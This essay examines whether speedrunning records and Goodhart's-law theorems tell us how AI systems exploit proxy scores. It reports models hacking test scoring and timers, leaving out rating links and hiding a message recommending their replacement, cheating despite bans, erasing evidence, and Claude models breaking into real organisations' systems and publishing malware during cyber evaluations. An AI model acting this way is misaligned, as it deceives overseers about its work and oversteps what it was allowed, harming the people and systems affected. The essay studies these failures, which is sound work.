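People can get extremely close to the floor on a score. On 31 October 2026, Niftski finished *Super Mario Bros.* in 4 minutes 54.299 seconds, which GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros speedrunner accidentally sets a world record* describes as two frames short of the perfect run. Velasco gives the gap as 33 milliseconds, or about 0.01% of the run. In June, when LeKukie ran 4:54.365, the gap was six frames, and by August it was four, according to TechSpot's *We're just four frames away from the perfect Super Mario Bros. speedrun* (2026). Walker (2026), in *Super Mario Bros. Speedrunners Are 0.1 Seconds Away From Perfection*, reports that Kosmic thought a perfect run, once considered impossible, might be only days away. Nobody seems to have managed one by early December, or to have beaten Niftski's time. (The 4:57.31 that TASVideos lists is not comparable, because the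 site starts the clock when the console comes on.)

"Perfect" here means equal to the best known tool-assisted run under the same rules. If the rules change, so does the best time. In *Submission #10708*, NJ4536 and Zawie (2026) used a cheat code that lets Mario pass through the left side of blocks. Their tool-assisted run takes 4:38.92, about 15 seconds less than Niftski's. They still avoided pressing left and right together, which makes Mario accelerate faster in the original game, as CyanBeast1, TomasPlays and colleagues (2026) explain in *Submission #10772*.

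Nobody has proved that 4:54.27 is the minimum even under the present rules. The controller's eight buttons allow 256 possible inputs per frame, and a run of that length has about 17,700 frames, so the number of possible runs has more than 42,000 digits. A proof could avoid checking them all by showing, for instance, that Mario can't cover the distance any faster, but it would also have to rule out every glitch that moves him without running. The best evidence that 4:54.27 is the minimum is that people have looked for a better route since 2011 and haven't found one. That is good evidence, but the same community's experts were wrong about code execution.

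### Do record times level off?

Most games have no known perfect run, so the next best option is to check whether record times are approaching a floor. The answer from the power law that Erdil and Sevilla fitted depends heavily on how many records the fit includes.

Adding up the model's improvements, log(R_t / R_{t+1}), over all future records gives the logarithm of the total improvement. Without noise, that is

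log(R_1 / R_∞) = e^α (1 + 2^β + 3^β + …)

The sum is finite only if β is below −1. In the fit to the first ten records of each category, the average α is −2.029 and the average β is −1.297. So e^α is about 0.131, the series in brackets adds up to about 3.97, and their product is about 0.52. Times would then level off at e^(−0.52), or 59% of the first record. Erdil and Sevilla's formula replaces the sum with an integral, which gives 64%. Only a little over half of the 0.52 comes from the nine improvements that the model was fitted to, and the rest is extrapolated.

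Noise lowers this floor. The random error in the fit has a variance of 0.7964 and acts on the logarithm of each improvement, so unusually large improvements raise the average more than unusually small ones reduce it. The average improvement is therefore e^(0.7964/2), or about 1.49, times the typical one. This raises the expected total to 0.78 and lowers the floor to about 46% of the first record. Because the total depends heavily on luck in the first few records, floors within one standard deviation range from about 36% to 59%.

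Categories also differ in β, with an estimated standard deviation of about 0.33. That would put 19% of categories above −1, where the sum grows without limit and times fall towards zero. In the fit to the first 50 records, the average β is −0.934 and the standard deviation is only 0.09, so the share of categories above −1 rises to about three-quarters.

Yet the two fits barely differ over the records that runners have set. After 49 improvements, leaving out noise, the typical time is 68% of the first record in the ten-record fit and 66% in the 50-record fit. One then levels off at 59%, while the other keeps falling very slowly, to 46% after a thousand improvements and 15% after a million. No game has a million records, and nobody will finish one in zero seconds, so a β above −1 means only that the curve has not yet bent towards its floor. People know how close *Super Mario Bros.* is to its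 floor because they studied the game frame by frame. They could not have learned this from the record curve alone.

### Why machine learning benchmarks look different

The exponents for speedruns and machine learning benchmarks measure different things, but Erdil and Sevilla take the weaker exponent for benchmarks, −0.573, as a sign that those benchmarks were still far from their best possible scores in 2021.

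The model uses the logarithm of the time for speedruns and the log-odds of the error rate *p*, log(p / (1 − p)), for benchmarks. Suppose one system cuts its error rate from 99% to 98% and another cuts it from 2% to 1%. On the log-odds scale, both improve by 0.70. On the log scale, the first improves by 0.01 and the second by 0.69. The two scales nearly agree when errors are rare, but a benchmark that starts with a high error rate can have quite different exponents on each.

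The benchmark histories are also short, averaging 3.8 improvements each in the fit. The speedrunning exponent from the first ten records, −1.297, is therefore a fairer comparison than −0.934. The gap between −1.297 and −0.573 is large, but some of it may come from the change of scale.

An exponent of −0.573 would eventually take the error rate to zero. Erdil and Sevilla doubt that this can happen on most benchmarks, and expect progress to slow as systems approach the lowest achievable error, which could be above zero if, for example, some test answers are wrong. They also tried a model in which improvements shrink exponentially, which would imply a floor above zero. It forecast the next result almost as well, with an average error of 10.8% compared with 10.6% for the power law, so the benchmark data can't settle whether there is a floor either. Because an error rate can't go below zero, this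 comparison is between two bounded scores and provides little evidence about a score with no limit.

### The console and the world outside it

Even with code execution, a player can't make the console do anything its hardware doesn't allow. More search may find quicker ways to take control, but there is little further control to gain.

A system can be small enough for players to take over completely and still be far too large to search exhaustively. The original Nintendo console has only 2,048 bytes of main memory, but those bytes can hold 2^16,384 combinations of values, a number with nearly 5,000 digits. Players have seen a tiny fraction of them.

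On a work computer, code execution is often closer to the start of an intrusion than the end. The machine may hold passwords, connect to other machines and send messages to people who trust it, and each of these gives the intruder further access. Exploits in a game have a deepest level, but it is hard to say what that level would be for an AI agent with access to a company's network.

Harm is similarly limited in games, and one recent result suggests why that matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats a proxy as a message of limited length about what people want. It proves that, unless the message is astronomically long, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the proxy will cause a catastrophe, and would do better to act without the proxy. But for any message length, some proxy lets an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities improve on the present state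 of affairs. The result doesn't give the capability threshold for any particular system, so we can't use it to determine whether an existing AI is past that point.

However strong the optimization, a speedrunning exploit can affect only what the console allows. Speedrunning therefore doesn't show what a strong optimizer would do if it could affect more than one machine, and its harmlessness is not evidence that such an optimizer would be harmless too.

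### Picking the best of many

Mathematicians usually write the proxy score as P = G + E, where G is the goal and E is the error. If the score has no limit, what happens to the goal as the proxy keeps rising depends largely on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition, in which an error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds *x* shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive *t*, and light-tailed otherwise. Normal distributions have light tails, and power laws have heavy ones.

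A small invented example shows the effect. Half the available options are good (G = 1) and half are poor (G = 0). An optimizer looks at *n* options and picks the one with the highest proxy score. The error has one of these distributions:

- normal, with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole difference between good and poor;
- exponential, with an average of 1;
- a power law, in which the chance of an error above *x* is (0.1/x)³ for any *x* over 0.1.

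The power-law error is usually tiny and exceeds 1 only one time in a thousand. The table shows the chance that the chosen option is good.

| Options examined | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 83% | 73% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 73% | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99% | 73% | 59% |

The proxy with power-law error starts out by far the most accurate but becomes the least accurate under heavy search. The very noisy proxy with normal error keeps getting better.

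This happens because a high score can come from a good option with a moderate error or from a poor option with a slightly larger one. If *f* is the density of the error, the odds that an option scoring *p* is good are f(p − 1) to f(p). For the normal error, they are e^(p − 0.5), which grows with the score. For the exponential error, they are always *e*, about 2.7 to 1. For the power law, they are (p / (p − 1))⁴, which approaches even odds as *p* increases. Under the power law, an error of 11 is only slightly rarer than an error of 10, so a score of 11 is little evidence that the option is good.

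The largest errors also grow at very different rates with the number of options. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) derives a formula for the typical largest of *n* draws from a power law. Here it gives 0.1 × (n / ln 2)^(1/3), which is about 1.1 for a thousand options and 11 for a million. The largest of a million normal errors is typically about 4.8. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, cover a family of distributions between these two, whose tails shrink like exp(−x^θ). Their expected largest value grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), which is slow unless θ is small.

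### What the theorems assume

Kwa and colleagues prove general versions of both outcomes. Suppose the goal and the error are independent, the goal has a finite average, and the error has a heavy tail of a standard, well-behaved kind that is sufficiently heavier than the goal's. If an optimizer accepts only options whose proxy score is above a threshold, then as the threshold rises, the average value of the goal returns to what it would be with no selection. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the average ends up no lower than it was without selection.

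Their positive result also requires independence. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential, and the goal has a finite average but no maximum, then the average goal grows without limit as the threshold rises. A normal error meets this condition, but the exponential error in the table does not.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) looks instead at the correlation between the goal and the proxy among the highest-scoring options. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the correlation falls to exactly zero and the goal stops improving, as in the table. When the goal and the error are both normal, the correlation also falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. When the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, the correlation becomes negative, so selecting harder makes the goal worse.

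When the goal also has a power-law tail, a heavy-tailed error makes the proxy fail only if the error's tail is heavier than the goal's. If extremely good outcomes are more common than extreme errors, the correlation rises to 1 and the proxy works very well. This may be true in areas such as startup investing, where a few successes are enormous.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough rule for how selective one can safely be. If the proxy's correlation with the goal is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of the options than √(ρ^(−2) − 1) can backfire. With a correlation of 0.9, that limit is nearly half of the options, and the correlation would have to be 0.99995 to select the top 1% safely. The rule is cautious because it marks where the correlation may disappear, not where outcomes become poor. In the example with the power-law error, the limit would be about the top 17%, although even choosing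 the best of ten options almost always gives a good result.

### Penalties for changing too much

AI developers have another defence. When they train a language model on a reward, they usually penalize it for moving too far from the model they started with. The standard penalty is KL divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the new model's outputs. Developers hope the penalty will keep the model away from unusual outputs, where the reward may be unreliable.

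Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed. The model can then always get an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small penalty. It can do this by producing outputs with a reward above *t* a fraction *c*/*t* of the time, which adds at least about *c* to the average.

Suppose *c* is 10 and the original model's chance of exceeding a reward of *x* is x^(−3). If the new model relies on outputs with rewards above 1,000, it must produce them 1% of the time, whereas the original produced them once in a billion times. The penalty is about 0.15. If it relies on outputs with rewards above a million, it must produce them only once in 100,000 times, and the penalty drops to 0.0003. If the original model's chance is instead e^(−x), the penalty is about 10 in both cases, so using rarer outputs doesn't lower it.

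The theorem shows that such a model exists but doesn't show that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the penalty both grow during training, which could still let the goal improve. They also tested a small and a medium-sized reward model and found that the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. Using the best adversarial input they found for the larger model 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only 0.026 while incurring a penalty of 13.35. But they couldn't search every possible input, and they measured the tail of the reward, which is only indirect evidence about the tail of its error.

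A different penalty can prevent this trick. Zhang and colleagues propose Rényi divergence, which weighs large increases in probability more heavily than KL divergence does. In the power-law example, one version gives a penalty of 11.5 for outputs above 1,000 and 18.4 for outputs above a million, so the penalty grows further into the tail. In their experiments, penalties of this kind reduced extreme rewards and kept the proxy closer to the goal than KL divergence did.

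Picking the best of *n* answers has a similar limit, because it can make any answer at most *n* times as likely as before. An optimizer that tries a hundred answers will therefore almost never find an error that occurs once in a billion. This protection weakens as *n* grows, as the power-law column in the table shows.

### When errors depend on the goal

The reassuring results for light tails assume that the error is independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues say that this assumption seems to fail in practice, and they give an example of what can go wrong. Let the goal be normal with a standard deviation of 1. When the goal is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2, and otherwise there is no error. Both have light tails, and the error averages zero for every value of the goal. Even so, almost all the very high scores come from mediocre options with large errors.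 The average goal settles at 1, the top of the noisy range, instead of rising without limit. (They give the limit as 0, but among the noisy options the better ones need less luck to reach a high score.)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case, in which the proxy's error averages zero and has the same variance for every value of the goal, but extreme errors are more common when the goal is very low. As selection gets stricter, the average value of the goal falls without limit. The proxy would pass any test that checked only the mean and variance of its error.

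*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and finds that the tail alone doesn't determine the outcome. If the goal and the error are jointly normal, and the goal varies more than the error, optimizing the proxy still raises the goal indefinitely, whatever the correlation between them. In another example, the errors follow a power law and large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. The goal then falls to its minimum whether the error's tail is heavier or lighter, though it surprisingly falls faster when the tail is lighter. To predict the effect of optimization, we therefore need to know which outcomes the large errors come with, as well as how heavy the tail is.

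El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how strongly past content shapes users' preferences. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the best proxy score got 61,099 on the proxy but only 986 on the goal, while another version scored 56,539 on the goal. The formula can't give a score above 10 million, but that bound was far too high to prevent this.

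### When a bound helps

A low enough bound can protect the goal. In the power-law example, suppose the designers record every proxy score above 1.5 as exactly 1.5 and choose at random among the ties. The optimizer then gains nothing from a huge error, so it stops selecting for one. With a million options, the chance of picking a good one rises from 59% to 96%.

Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but point out that it can create a new error. Stock market returns have heavy tails, so a trading agent with a capped reward would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. For Atari games, researchers routinely limit each change in score to between −1 and 1. A cap is harmless if the extreme scores it hides are mostly errors, but not if they are mostly real.

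Suppose instead that the error in the example can never exceed 100. Only one error in a billion would have reached that level anyway, so the limit will almost never affect an optimizer that examines a million options, and its chance of picking a good one is still about 59%. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with a finite number of possible inputs has a largest possible reward, so its reward can't be strictly heavy-tailed. They call the reward effectively heavy-tailed if it can take large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

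Even a score limited to between 0 and 1 can lead to reward hacking. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) study bounded rewards and call a reward heavy-tailed when many answers score close to the maximum. They model the chance of scoring within *u* of the maximum as about u^(1/κ), so about 0.01% of answers score within 0.01 of the maximum when κ = 0.5, and about 40% do when κ = 5. They find that picking the highest-scoring answer works well when top scores are rare, but that a more cautious rule is better when they are common, since the reward model may be badly wrong about the answers it rates most highly. Their method estimates κ for each prompt and adjusts how aggressively it selects.

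### Why speedrunning can't settle the question

A speedrun's score has a nearby limit that runners can almost reach. Niftski can gain at most two more frames on the known route in *Super Mario Bros.*, so if his time were a proxy for something else, further optimization could hardly make the two diverge. A company maximizing its profits has no comparable limit, so this reasoning doesn't apply to it.

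Leaderboards also record only P, while the theorems depend on E and on how E varies with G. The tail of E can't be worked out from the way records improve, either. Erdil and Sevilla calculated what distribution of attempts would produce their power law if every attempt came from the same distribution. With an exponent of −1, exceptionally fast times would become rarer faster than an exponential, which would be a very light tail. But runners' attempts don't come from a fixed distribution, because their methods keep improving, and the calculated tail would be that of P rather than E.

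Better data from inside a bounded range would not resolve the main uncertainty. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot a case in which the goal and the error both follow power laws and the error is usually very small. The correlation between the proxy and the goal turns negative only among roughly the top one in four million options. Someone who tested the proxy on a million options would probably conclude that it was safe to optimize.

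## Does it matter that runners look for exploits on purpose?

Speedrunners set out to break games. People usually give an AI system a task, such as repairing a program or answering customers, because they want it done properly. So a critic can object that speedrunning shows what happens when clever people attack a system, while the AI system isn't attacking anything.

This objection doesn't apply when someone tells an AI system to look for flaws. Mozilla did this with Firefox, and a criminal could do the same. But the argument from speedrunning is mostly about exploits that turn up when the person who set the task wanted something else.

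### Failures that need no opponent

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways optimizing a proxy can go wrong. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but can measure only a proxy, and who accepts only options that score above some threshold.

"Regressional" failure comes from noise. An option with a very high score probably owes part of it to luck, so it tends to be worse than its score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If the score is the goal value plus noise, and the two are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, an option that scores 4 has an average goal value of 2. The regulator can correct for this by halving every score, and the option with the highest score still has the highest expected goal value.

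"Extremal" failure happens when optimization reaches scores outside the range in which anyone checked the proxy. For example, an instrument may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Embedded Agency* points out that this kind of failure is harder to anticipate than noise because the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes sharply.

In "causal" failure, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by altering them, without teaching the students anything.

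"Adversarial" failure needs another agent with goals of its own, but that agent doesn't have to be hostile. Manheim and Garrabrant include "cobra effects", named after a possibly untrue story about colonial India. British officials offered money for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. The breeders wanted the reward and had no quarrel with the officials. In the simplest model, an incentive changes the agent's goal to

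G_after = G_before + M

where *M* is the regulator's metric. Many speedrunners enjoy breaking games whether or not there is a record to win, so for them *G_before* matters a great deal. The boat-racing agent in *CoastRunners* had no taste for cheating before its training, and the score was enough.

An AI system can therefore damage a goal without wanting to. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "adversarial" more narrowly, to mean that the AI system actively manipulates the proxy. It says that the models in its experiments weren't capable enough to do this, so the damage it measured had other causes. It also warns that its results may not hold for models that can manipulate the proxy.

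### What blind search finds

An evolutionary algorithm copies candidate solutions with random changes, keeps the copies that score best and repeats the process. It has no plan and no information about the score's purpose, so it is a good test of whether exploits require intent.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' own accounts of such searches. In one, the algorithm had to repair a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. The search produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers to be out of order.

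Another search found an exploit at a deeper layer, in how a simulator stored numbers. A researcher wanted software that would bring an aircraft to a smooth stop on a carrier. The search found a braking force so large that it exceeded the largest number the simulator could store and rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded a gentle landing and gave a perfect score. The parallel universes in *Super Mario 64* depend on a similar problem with oversized numbers, but this algorithm found its exploit without any information about the size limit on numbers in a computer.

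Some of these results look like cunning, though nothing in the process intended to deceive anyone. In an experiment with self-copying programs, Charles Ofria tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds later rose anyway, because the surviving programs stopped copying themselves whenever they received the inputs he used in the test. His deletions had spared programs that copied quickly only outside the test.

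Lehman and colleagues picked the collection's 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits". The anecdotes show that blind search can find exploits, but not how often it does.

In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolutionary method from the 1970s to train a neural network on *Q\*bert*, an Atari game about hopping between platforms. In each round, the method tried 798 random variations of the network and took a weighted average of the best 50. It found a way of finishing the first level that stopped the game from moving on to the second. The platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, compared with a previous best of about 24,000. According to Lehman and colleagues, the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

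The exploit was unreliable. The finished network got the huge score in only 8 of 30 test games, which began slightly differently from one another. Only one of the three training runs in the main comparison had an average score high enough to involve the bug.

The same method did badly in *Seaquest*, in which the player controls a submarine. The agent learned to dive to the bottom and shoot left and right until it ran out of oxygen. Chrabaszcz and colleagues think the search got stuck there because this easy strategy scores much better than random play. In *Q\*bert*, finishing the first level earned points, so ordinary progress led the search to the bug, which then gave points immediately.

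### Exploits that pay only at the end

The steps toward code execution usually earn no points along the way. Suppose an exploit takes twenty steps with ten choices at each, only one sequence works, and the score doesn't change until the last step. A random sequence has one chance in 10²⁰ of working. A machine that tried a million sequences a second would need about three million years on average. If each correct step raised the score a little, 200 tries would be enough.

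The search is faster if many sequences work. If a million of the 10²⁰ sequences worked, the machine would take about three years on average to find one.

Blind search can also reach an exploit that takes many steps if the early steps happen to be rewarded for some other reason. Lehman and colleagues mention a leading theory that feathers first evolved to regulate dinosaurs' temperature and only later became useful for flight. The treasure-chest trick in *Ocarina of Time* was a similar stepping stone to the credits warp. But in most twenty-step sequences, some of the steps won't be useful on their own.

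A searcher that understands the system doesn't need those accidents. It can start from the result it wants and work out what would produce it, much as OnehundredthCoin worked out which instructions the processor would read from the graphics chip. Even partial knowledge greatly shrinks the search. If the searcher can work out fifteen of the twenty steps and must guess the other five, only 100,000 combinations remain. If it can only rule out eight of the ten choices at every step, about a million remain, which the same machine could try in about a second.

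A deep exploit usually requires a good model of the system and a reason to keep working while the score stays flat. Runners keep working because they want to break the game. An AI system's task might give it a reason to, particularly if it can't do the task honestly. An agent that expects to succeed honestly 60% of the time has little reason to try an exploit that works 20% of the time, but if it has no chance of succeeding honestly, the exploit improves its odds. *The Troy Moment* (2026) calls the precursor to this "persistence". An agent that keeps optimizing after exhausting the legitimate options can slide from doing the task into searching for a loophole.

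Unlike runners, an agent with a task also has a reason to stop once an exploit earns it the maximum score, since a deeper one would add nothing. The team that achieved code execution in *Super Mario Bros.* kept going even though ordinary play was faster, because they wanted the achievement itself. We should therefore expect AI systems doing tasks to use the easiest exploit they can find, and to attempt a long one only when no easier one works.

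### Unrequested exploits in tests

In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do by themselves, reported many cases of models exploiting its tests without being asked to. Its report, *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, concentrates on OpenAI's o3. The model hacked the scoring in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it did so in every run. METR suggests that o3 may have done this more often on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function there, though the tasks may also be harder.

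In one case, o3 had to write a fast program. It found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed to take almost no time.

The boat agent in *CoastRunners* could not have known that its designers wanted a race. But when METR asked o3 whether its plan in the fast-program task followed the user's intention, it answered "no" all ten times. On some other tasks, it reliably said that its hacks were what the user wanted. These answers show that o3 could recognise a hack when asked, but they don't establish why it hacked. METR also considers whether models treat the tests as a kind of game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. If so, they resemble speedrunners more than the objection assumes.

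METR's tests give o3 no reward. METR thinks that o3 learned to cheat in training, where cheating did earn a reward, and that the habit carried over to similar settings. People who took the tests could earn money for a high score, but METR knows of only one who hacked a task as the models did. People occasionally cheated in easier ways, such as starting the clock late.

Some of o3's hacks reach the deepest of the layers used for games, because they changed the running code that evaluated its work. But an agent that normally writes code can reach that layer in a step or two, while runners may need months. METR describes the hacks as straightforward and says that o3 openly explained them. These hacks are good evidence that a model will exploit a flaw nobody asked it to look for, but weak evidence that it will plan a long exploit.

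Models also exploit flaws in tasks that don't involve code. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested models in eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one, a customer service agent had to give every customer a link for rating its performance, but could improve its ratings by leaving the link out when the customer was angry. In another, an email assistant could hide a message that recommended replacing it. Every leading model they tested gamed at least some of its tasks in most of the settings. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found similar behaviour in models that had not been trained on the particular tasks. These exploits needed very little planning, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues made theirs easy so that they could also test weaker models.

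### Long plans in pursuit of a task

Some accidents in 2026 provide better evidence about planning. In July, days after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident and in September published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each test, a model had to obtain secret information from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet.

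In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. It needed an account to do this, and when one way of getting an account failed, it looked for another. Fifteen outside systems installed the software, and the model used what it learned from one of them to enter a security company's database. None of the preparation would have helped it get the secret it was after unless the rest of the plan worked, so a blind search would have had almost no chance of finding this sequence.

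Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. It identified two other problems, recklessness and biased reasoning. A reckless model tends to continue a task even when this could cause harm, and a model with biased reasoning interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, it still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

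These incidents count against the claim that only someone who wants to break a system will work through a long exploit. However, they don't show an AI system attacking during ordinary work, because the models had been told to break into a computer. The models chose targets nobody had meant to give them, and they ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe, though only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed possible signs of internet access.

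The behaviour also varies between models. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would have done on the real internet.

### Does it help to forbid exploits?

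Speedrunners generally keep to the rules of their category, but telling an AI system not to exploit flaws may not stop it. METR tested o3 on one task, running each version of the instructions 20 times. Telling the model to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to hack in most runs. When the instructions presented the task as helping scientists do research with real-world consequences, it hacked in 14 of 20 runs.

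Newer models seem to respond better to instructions not to cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 23 security puzzles under three sets of instructions. One set didn't mention cheating. Another told the models to solve the puzzles legitimately, without searching for the solution online or in the test's own files. The strictest set listed the banned actions and warned that the test was monitored and that cheating would mean automatic failure.

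| Instructions | Tasks with attempted cheating | Passes with cheating | Honest passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about cheating | 33.0% | 78 | 132 |
| Plain ban | 18.6% | 30 | 174 |
| Ban with a threat of failure | 8.5% | 11 | 174 |

(The figures for the plain ban cover 21 models, because one model's run was invalid.)

The 33.0% overstates how often models disobeyed, since it includes models that used a search tool they had been given to look up solutions when nobody had told them not to. The 8.5% is also hard to interpret, because if cheating means automatic failure, even a model that cares only about passing has a reason to stop. The plain ban is a fairer test of whether models respect what the user wants, and under it they still tried to cheat on nearly a fifth of the tasks.

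Honest passes rose under both bans, so some models had probably been cheating on puzzles they could solve honestly, not only as a last resort.

The bans also changed how models cheated. Between the first and last sets of instructions, the number of tasks with forbidden web searches fell from 161 to 25, while the number in which models looked for the answer in the test environment rose from 15 to 20. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the instructions may redirect some cheating instead of removing it. But each model tried each puzzle only once per set of instructions, so the small rise may be due to chance. In seven cases under the strictest instructions, a model mentioned the ban in its reasoning and then broke it.

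In other tests, instructions sometimes had larger effects and sometimes clearly failed. Kouremetis and colleagues cite an experiment in which strict instructions cut a model's cheating rate from over 85% to as low as 1% on coding tasks it could pass only by cheating. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) found that instructions alone worked well on 30 impossible tasks, but a single contrary sentence from the user undid most of the improvement. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes an internal OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to use particular software and added code to erase the evidence.

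Giving the model an honest alternative may help more. In one test, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues asked models to summarise several articles, one of which was missing, and some models invented a summary for it. When the instructions said to skip any task they couldn't do, the rate of invented summaries fell below 3% for every model except Grok, at 7%. Permission to give up worked less well on coding problems with a faulty test.

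They also tried forbidding the exact exploit in each setting. This nearly eliminated cheating in a sales task but had much less effect on the coding problems. As they point out, users won't normally know every possible exploit, so real bans will be less specific and probably less effective. Before 2026, for example, nobody could have written a rule against using a beetle to take over *Super Mario Bros.* A general ban on exploits would cover that trick, but it would work only if the model recognized the trick as an exploit.

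## Does it matter that a whole community does the searching?

A speedrunner looking for a new glitch starts with everything that other players have found. An AI system working on a single task may have no such community to learn from, so what speedrunners have found together over decades could be a poor guide to what it would find.

### How glitch hunters work

Glitch hunting is slow and mostly manual. According to Forward and colleagues, hunters take a game's code apart to see how it works, try to recreate odd events that other players report, and sometimes just repeat the same actions in case something goes wrong. One such event helped a *Super Mario 64* player through a level, and people believe a cosmic ray caused it by flipping a single bit in the game's memory.

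Glitch hunters seldom use fuzzers or symbolic execution, which treats a program's inputs as unknowns and solves for the values that reach each part of the code. A standard fuzzer might miss many glitches because it is designed to detect crashes, and a game usually keeps running when Mario passes through a wall.

Players also build on one another's finds. In a TASVideos forum thread, *Your glitch discoveries*, a player recalls that someone else found a way to slip into a wall during a boss fight in the Game Boy game *Trip World*. The player tried the same thing with other bosses while watching the character's horizontal speed in memory, and found several more ways.

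Forward and colleagues took their 237 glitches from a fan-run wiki and attributed 107 of them, or 45%, to faults of "time and state", in which the game does things in the wrong order or loses track of what has happened. In *Super Mario 64*, for example, Mario starts a race by approaching a turtle called Koopa the Quick. If Mario is in the air at that moment, the clock doesn't start until he lands. Players fire him from cannon to cannon until he lands at the finish, and he wins in zero seconds. A patient player could discover this without reading any code.

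These faults made up 28% of the glitches in *Super Mario Bros.* and 54% of those in *Super Mario 64*, while mistakes in handling inputs and numbers fell from 50% to 5%. Forward and colleagues suggest that programmers had gained experience and better languages by 1996. But the code had grown from about 8,000 lines to more than 600,000, which left many more interactions to get wrong. *Super Mario 64* supplies 62 of the 107 faults, so the 45% depends heavily on one game. The wiki also lists only what players found and thought worth recording, so it would leave out the kinds of flaw their methods tend to miss.

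### Seventeen years at one barrier

In *The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker*, a magical barrier blocks the way to the final area until late in the game. Kotaku's *Wind Waker Speedrunner Finds Glitch People Thought Was Impossible* reports that by August 2016, players who suspected they could get past it had been searching for about five years and were offering at least $800 to anyone who succeeded. A runner called Girtana1 then posted a video that showed the hero on the far side but not how he got there. Other players were so sceptical that Girtana1 took it down. Another runner, LinkOscuro, soon got through as well, in the high-definition remake.

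At first, nobody understood how the trick worked. Girtana1 managed it again in early 2017 while software recorded his controller inputs. Kotaku's *One Glitch Just Completely Changed Wind Waker HD Speedrunning* reports that other runners used the recording to work out a fairly consistent method. A year later, players found another trick that removed the luck from reaching the last boss, according to Kotaku Australia.

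The method needed a burst of speed that the original GameCube version doesn't allow. In 2019 players found a completely different way through in that version. They fired so many arrows that the game removed other objects to free memory, and the barrier was one of them, Kotaku Australia explains. Zelda Dungeon's *Wind Waker Barrier Skip Finally Discovered* credits several runners and puts the wait at 17 years. (Forward and colleagues say that the first accidental success took years to reproduce, but in the remake it took only about six months.)

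The first success in the remake was partly luck, and a lone player might never have repeated it. The recording let people who had not found the trick explain it. Even after five years of failure, players had little idea how close they were.

### More searchers, more time or more ability

"More optimization" can mean more searchers, more time or more ability per searcher. Speedrunning mostly varies the first two. Many people have joined over the decades, but they are presumably no cleverer than the people who started it. Predictions about powerful AI are largely about greater ability, so a sceptic can say that speedrunning shows a crowd pooling its discoveries and is weak evidence about a single optimizer that grows stronger.

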